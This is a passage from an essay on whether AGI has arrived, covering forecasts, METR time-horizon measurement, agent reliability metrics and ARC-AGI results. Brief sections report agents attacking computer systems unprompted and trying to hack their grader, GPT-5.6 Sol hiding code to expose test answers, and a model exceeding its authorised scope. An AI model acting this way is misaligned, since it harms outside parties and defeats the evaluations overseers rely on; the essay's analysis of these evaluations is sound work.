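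Quattrociocchi and colleagues also distrust the evidence for AGI. Long before the current models, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. Developers now train systems on benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. In medical studies they cite, models stayed suspiciously accurate when important information, such as scans, was missing, and small changes to the questions made their answers unstable.

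Their most useful example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of the same news outlets under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was noted in the material they were given. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as proof that similar answers can come from very different processes. Chen and colleagues do not require machines to think like people, so a different process is no objection to their view. But they should still count the overconfidence against the models, because it is a fault in what the models do and would be a serious one in an accountant or a nurse.

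In a separate reply to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which models generate text already explains their behaviour, so nobody needs to infer intelligence as well. To establish AGI, he thinks, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. This standard is too strict, because every program's behaviour follows from its mechanism. No computer could ever meet it, and a complete account of the brain would disqualify people as well. Vannacci also overstates how well language models are understood. Bergen says of them that "we do not understand why we were successful", and knowing that a model predicts tokens does not explain how it arrives at a correct proof.

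### Brockman and Huang

Company leaders have made similar claims with much less argument. R&D World reports that earlier in 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He thought it was "extremely clear" that AGI would come within a couple of years. He expected it to still be uneven, but with even its worst performance good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

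By September he had gone further, saying at the briefing for GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Only days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

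Astra was better than its predecessor at the computer work that Brockman had singled out. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, whereas its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But it scored only 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps, Business Standard reports. People might not score 100% on these tests either, but the results suggest that Astra falls short of the AGI Brockman had described a few months earlier, a machine that can do almost any intellectual task at a computer.

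Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, but he meant only an AI agent that could create an app that goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. Marcus could agree with Huang about what these agents can and can't do, but not about calling them AGI.

### The case for AGI within a few years

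People who expect AGI soon can accept much of what sceptics say about current models. They think these faults will not last, for several reasons that support one another.

People who argue that AGI is near or already here start from trends. Models' scores on tests of ability have risen steadily for years, and so has the length of the tasks they can complete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, often argues this way. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Semafor reported that he had said in January that powerful AI might be two years away and that, at the current rate, AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything".

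Steady trends suggest that reaching AGI depends less on a new discovery. If the same methods have produced improvement year after year, a forecaster can expect more of it without knowing which technical change will cause it. But test scores may improve faster than useful work does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google that AI performs much worse than the forecasts imply and that the gap is growing.

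Another argument for the same conclusion is that AI has repeatedly overcome earlier obstacles. Researchers once treated chess, Go and conversation as signs of real intelligence, and they changed the standard each time a machine met it. AI has overcome more recent obstacles within a few years, as with on-the-spot reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or within months, as Karpathy found with coding agents. Brockman described an engineer at OpenAI who could not get one model to handle difficult low-level systems work. When the engineer gave the next version a design document, Brockman said, it wrote the software, added monitoring and kept improving the performance until the result was what the engineer wanted.

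This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that language models will never do some particular thing, but a weaker reason to expect researchers to overcome the remaining obstacles on schedule. Marcus says he has heard for 25 years that researchers would solve the problem next year with a little more data. The obstacles they overcame most quickly also tend to be ones where a program can check the answer, and storing new memories is not one of them. A sceptic who can explain why an ability is hard to train in the usual way, as Patel tried to do for learning on the job, has a better case than one who only points out that models still lack it.

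Forecasters who expect AGI soon often doubt that such abilities are missing in any deep sense. Greenblatt made this reply to Patel about learning, and the AI Futures Project treats "research taste" similarly. This is the judgement to choose ideas worth testing, and many people regard it as the main thing human researchers still contribute. The project places taste on a scale that runs through the human range. In a typical run of its model, adjusted to fit the latest evidence, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Extending the recent rate of improvement in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how the project treats uncertainty about the model's settings. This calculation is sensible if taste can be measured on such a scale, but meaningless if taste depends on something models lack entirely, and the calculation cannot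 show which is true.

The last reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models are getting better at building their successors. Models write code and run experiments, so researchers can test more ideas in a month. Some of those ideas produce a better model, which does more of the next round of work. If this effect strengthens as models improve, forecasts based on the old pace will underestimate progress.

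The AI Futures Project interprets METR's study of Anthropic as showing that using AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even if that speed-up stayed constant, ten years of ordinary progress would take about six. Someone could therefore agree with Karpathy about how much work remains and still expect it to be finished years earlier, provided the speed-up applies to the difficult parts.

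### The AI Futures forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the most definite dates for this argument. They forecast when two kinds of AI system will arrive. A company would rather have a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All of the forecasters expect the first system in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

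Only the Top-Expert-Dominating AI would clearly be AGI on most definitions, and it would far exceed some of them. A superhuman researcher might still be bad at managing a shop or comforting a patient. The forecasters expect it to lead to AGI because it could quickly invent whatever was missing, including a better way to learn. The same step changed Patel's mind, and the short forecast depends heavily on it.

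Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data about Anthropic, including employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is less reassuring than it appears. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulated futures in their existing model that match METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Progress may simply have been faster than they expected, but a model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about what follows. They say they could not firmly establish why it failed.

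Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter, and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### What they concede

Hardly anyone who makes these arguments claims that present systems are dependable. Brockman calls the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still poor at some very basic ones. He expects AGI to be jagged too, and thinks uneven abilities are compatible with general intelligence as long as the weakest ones are good enough.

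People also still direct the research that AI is speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and most of the acceleration came from using models as assistants. METR also saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is quoted as saying METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Yet the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 requires the most important human contributions to become unnecessary within about a year.

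Amodei, like the sceptics, is concerned about reliability. One of his two reasons for wanting slower development is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. He notes that similar but less serious incidents have happened at Anthropic. Such agents are skilled enough to be dangerous but cannot be trusted to stick to a task, so an employer might reasonably refuse to let them work alone.

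### Commercial interests and calls to slow down

Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, and Brockman was launching a product when he welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Amodei's company sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, within months of his first essay on slowing down. All three gain if investors believe that AI will soon do most human work. Their predictions therefore deserve less weight, though they may still be right.

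A company has a less obvious motive to exaggerate when it is asking for limits on itself. Outlook India reported in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to make this slower pace possible, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* Huang opposed a slowdown, which fits both his interests and his low opinion of what the agents can do.

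So far the companies have offered to give up little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legal limits on using new models to improve the next ones. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days before using a new frontier model this way, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

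The calls for restraint are weak evidence of how close AGI is, because the companies making them have given up so little. The warnings may still be sincere, since a company that stopped alone might only hand its lead to a rival. Outside evaluators could provide better evidence, and Anthropic did let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions, which critics complained about, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders still cannot check much of the evidence behind the shortest forecasts.

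## Whether agents are reliable enough for long work

A job that takes a person a day can take an agent hundreds of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. LeCun's calculation about tokens also applies to steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 500 steps, it is below 1%.

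The calculation greatly understates the chances of an agent that repairs most of its mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 90%. Programmers work this way. They write code with bugs in it, run it to see what breaks, and fix it. An agent can do the same when something exposes the mistake, such as an error message or a failed test. It is less likely to correct a mistake that nothing exposes, for example if it misreads a client's request at the start and then completes the wrong task without further errors.

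Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. When Qwen3, a Chinese model, reasoned before answering, its accuracy stayed fairly steady up to the hundredth turn. Asking a model to check its work doesn't always help, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

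### A constant failure rate

In most jobs it is unclear what counts as a step. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

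The same formula gives the longest task an agent can do at any other success rate p, which is h × ln p / ln 0.5. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, has an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. An employer who needs 99% success could only give it tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less.

Ord found that the formula fitted the available data about as well as a more complicated curve. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord warned that this might only reflect a mixture of stronger and weaker people.

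### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, which explains its method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It collects tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and averages the successful times (using a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts). Where it has no reliable times, it generally uses an expert's estimate. It then puts an AI model in a harness, runs it about six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

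p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, h is again the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A 16-hour horizon refers to the time professionals need for a task, not the time an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals also start each task without background, as a freelancer or new employee would, so somebody who already knew the project would need less time. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If that gap still held, 16 hours of software work would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes of clicking through websites.

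In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months (212 and 213 days). Growth then sped up. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for the 80% horizon, are closer to four months.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, implies an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. So Mythos was less reliable than the formula predicts on tasks well below its 50% horizon.

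METR's curve can accommodate this because β is adjustable. So can the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's formula. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. If 16 hours is treated as an estimate rather than a minimum, both METR's curve (with β about 0.84) and the Weibull curve (with k about 0.69) pass exactly through the two Mythos figures. They still give different predictions for work that needs near-certain success.

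| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |

Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis of METR's data in which k was below 1 for every AI model, meaning that the failure rate fell as a task went on. The value was mostly around 0.6 for the models and about 0.37 for people. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord adds that the Weibull curve in that analysis gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. He considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data cannot show which curve is right.

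A falling failure rate would be good news for long work, because an agent that had started well would probably finish. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that METR's curve cannot establish that the rate falls. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest, regardless of task length. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. A single constant failure rate would give it an 80% horizon of 50 minutes, but its actual 80% horizon is 38 minutes. The agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a single rate would predict, entirely because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard, and its failure rate never changes during any task.

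Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. When Zhao used them to re-examine METR's older dataset, the results for the five strongest models suggested that the failure rate rose as tasks went on, rather than staying constant or falling. In the newer dataset, this evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint written with substantial AI help, and its results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less reliable as they get further into a task.

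The choice of curve may also exaggerate how unreliable Mythos is on shorter tasks. In a note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) explains that its curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models at the time, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Lowering Mythos's 50% horizon by a fifth and raising its 80% horizon by a third, both much smaller changes, would make its figures consistent with a constant failure rate.

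Something similar happened with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's original figures were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. By March 2026, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, the figures were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. A constant failure rate would give a ratio of 0.32, so the model did worse than the formula on the original figures and better on the later ones.

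### Long tasks and cheating

The measurements are least reliable for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. Estimated times can be badly wrong. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who wrote one of the tasks points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of that task and 10 for the hard version.

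A handful of tasks can therefore change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but only about 7 hours when METR left out the public tasks. The model had done very well on a few public tasks about making AI programs run better. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in the measure. METR also tried counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved, because the curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

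A doubling of the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also counts against a constant failure rate per minute, which would have made difficulty rise more over that range.

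In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a usable figure because the model cheated. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark it. On another, it extracted concealed source code that gave details of the expected answer.

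METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, many times longer than any task in the collection. METR does not consider any of these measurements robust.

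The lowest figure is the most relevant to an employer, because an agent that tricks the marking program has not done the work. That figure may still understate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the rules had been clearer.

METR's finding that horizons have grown quickly holds despite most of these problems. Horizons have risen from seconds to many hours, so an error of a factor of two in one model's figure makes little difference to the overall trend. But the figures are too rough to show whether a particular agent can be left alone with a particular job. In the METR note on the measure's limits, one of the measure's designers could not say whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

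### Running the same task again

An average success rate does not show whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so its users can learn which tasks to give it. Or it may have a 70% chance of success at every task, so someone has to check all of its work.

Researchers measure an agent's reliability by running the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters to a programmer who can test several answers and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters more for an agent that serves customers, because each customer gets only one attempt. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass@5 is 99.8% and its pass^5 is 17%.

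An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next run, but its results are not completely random. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an estimate that the 50% horizon becomes about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter if an agent has to succeed in four runs out of four. It would become four times shorter if agents failed at a constant rate that was the same for every task, so agents are more consistent than that simple model implies.

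Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carried out a much broader test and presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The Princeton team, which includes Narayanan, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. (The original set had 50 such tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

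Each model did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then looked for broken rules and judged how serious each violation was. The researchers calculated twelve metrics in four groups from these results.

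| Group | What the metrics cover | What happened as models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Same outcome, same types of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Most models already did well on failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining them | Calibration improved clearly; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
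| Safety (2) | Keeping to the rules, severity of harm when rules are broken | Markedly fewer violations |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from its confidence which results to check. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the newest models were worse at discrimination than earlier ones.

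Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety, because an average would hide the rare disasters of an agent that behaved well 99% of the time. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. Many models coped better with broken tools than with a harmless change in wording. The most common safety violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds.

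The finding on consistency depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define it. For each task they calculate

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and then average over all tasks. At p = 0.9 the result is 0.8², or 0.64. The chance of five successes in five runs is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Those numbers look similar, but they measure different things. At p = 0.1 the consistency score is again 0.64, because the agent fails dependably, while the chance of five successes is 1 in 100,000. (With only five runs per task, the measured score would average about 0.71 in both cases, because so few runs understate how much results vary.)

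An agent's success rate could therefore improve from 10% to 90% on every task without any change in its consistency score. The agent would be far more useful, and its pass^5 would reflect that. The consistency score separates consistency from ability, as intended, but agents may have become more dependable in practice even if their consistency has improved little.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used one harness for each. Their safety scores rely on a language model's judgement. Other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. They also switched off the randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

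They reject the objection that a capable enough model would automatically be reliable. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, they say, but current models do fail, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One might fail on the same recognisable tasks every time, which a company can plan for, while the other fails on different tasks each day.

### Each further nine

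Karpathy expects the remaining failures to disappear slowly, because he thinks each further nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. His example is self-driving cars, which performed impressively in demonstrations long before anyone could safely ride in one without a driver ready to take over. Waymo now sells rides in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, but this took well over a decade of work, the cars only serve certain areas, and they can still call on remote staff for help.

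Self-driving cars show that a good demonstration can come many years before a dependable product, but agents for office work won't necessarily take as long. A car needs extraordinary reliability because one mistake can kill someone, whereas a mistake in a draft report usually wastes a little time. People can also review an agent's work before it takes effect, which Rabanser and colleagues think is why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable.

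Equal work for each nine is also compatible with a short wait. Under a constant failure rate, each further nine requires a failure rate about ten times lower, which takes about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. Ord put this at about two years per nine, when horizons were doubling every seven months. With a four-month doubling time it would be about 13 months. The number of doublings needed to go from 80% to 99% on tasks of a fixed length is

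log₂(ln 0.8 / ln 0.99) ≈ 4.5

which would take about 18 months. An agent that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time would have successors that complete them 99% of the time within a year and a half. Someone can therefore accept Karpathy's claim about nines and still reject his decade, as long as the doublings continue.

The estimate is longer if the failure rate isn't constant. The same improvement takes about 22 months on METR's curve and 26 on the Weibull curve, using the versions that pass through both Mythos figures. A more serious problem is that no one has measured a 99% horizon. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at high reliability to do the same. METR says that checking this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect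 agent would score only 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon.

### Human help and authorised scope

Agents can be useful at work without being reliable on their own, because people can correct them along the way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. METR tests agents without human help, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. An intervention may take anything from a one-line correction to an hour of fixing errors, and the time an employer saves depends on how long it takes.

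Agents that can handle longer tasks won't necessarily need proportionally less human intervention. METR suggests that if an agent needs half as many interventions, each one may take longer, because the agent will fail in more complicated ways. Some work also needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, especially when errors are serious and hard to detect. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues want agents that act more independently to meet higher reliability standards. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but they would not consider it fit to act alone.

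An agent also has to stay within the authority its employer has given it. OpenAI reportedly shelved the October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A higher success rate would not necessarily solve this, because an agent can exceed its authority and still finish the task correctly.

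## Whether systems can handle problems unlike their training

An agent that is dependable at familiar tasks can still fail when the work changes. Sceptics such as Marcus expect this of language models, because they think the models rely on problems resembling their training data. The most direct tests are puzzles that researchers designed to be unfamiliar. On the hardest of these, the best models scored below 1% in March 2026 and close to 100% by September.

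### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's case against ordinary tests is that developers can buy skill. They can write expert knowledge into a program, or let it practise millions of times. A chess program made in either way may be unable to play draughts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For a system that reaches a required level of skill at a task, his measure is roughly

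generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over all the tasks in the range. Priors are what the system knew at the start. Generalisation difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from anything the system has practised.

Suppose Ana and Ben get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, Ana after 50 hours of lessons and Ben after 500. Ana seems to be the better learner, unless she already spoke Spanish. If Ben had memorised the answers to that exam, an examiner could not judge his ability to learn from his mark.

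Chollet expresses these quantities as amounts of information, based on the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. No general method can find the shortest program, so nobody can calculate a system's score exactly. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. It also explains why a good mark in a law exam is weak evidence of a language model's intelligence, since the model was trained on far more law than any student reads, probably including many past questions with their answers. Chollet has compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

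*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) contains the objection that the everyday idea of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, although efficient learning is clearly a sign of it. A system that has already learned a job is useful however much practice it needed, so an employer may not care how efficiently it learned until the job changes.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

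Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to put his measure into practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now maintains it as the ARC-AGI series. In the original version, a solver sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a puzzle that Willison (2024) describes, the solver must draw a line between single blue squares and colour in blue every rectangle that the line crosses. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles helps little.

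Language models' best scores on these puzzles rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still called the result a surprising and important advance. On ARC-AGI-2, which requires solvers to combine several rules, scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

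Even on these puzzles, developers can supply some of the skill through a model's design and training data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that solved about 76% of the original version's public test puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one chip. Its designers had built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the model and created extra training examples by altering existing ones. The model solved only about 17% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and it isn't a general-purpose system.

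ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 simple games. The agent receives no instructions or stated goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the agent has to find out what each action does, how the guards behave and what counts as winning. The earlier puzzles didn't require this exploration because they presented all the useful information at the start.

The scoring also changed. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, an agent's score on each level it completes is

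(human actions / agent actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, with more weight on later levels. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1%. Thinking costs nothing, and only actions in the game count. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that an agent solved 63% of the games. It could have completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard.

That standard is demanding. At launch, it was the second-best result among ten first-time players. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

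| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | Not specified |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% | Not specified |
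| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% | Not specified |

### What the two harnesses measure

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model keeps only the notes it has written between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the older parts of a long session.

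In July, OpenAI had complained that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also could no longer see its earliest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoided such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

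Memory mattered even more for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% should be compared with the 62.7%, because both scores came from the Standard harness.

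But the 99.9% is also a real result, because neither memory feature tells the model anything about the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after each move and had only her notes would presumably do badly too. It is different when people build a strategy into the harness. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

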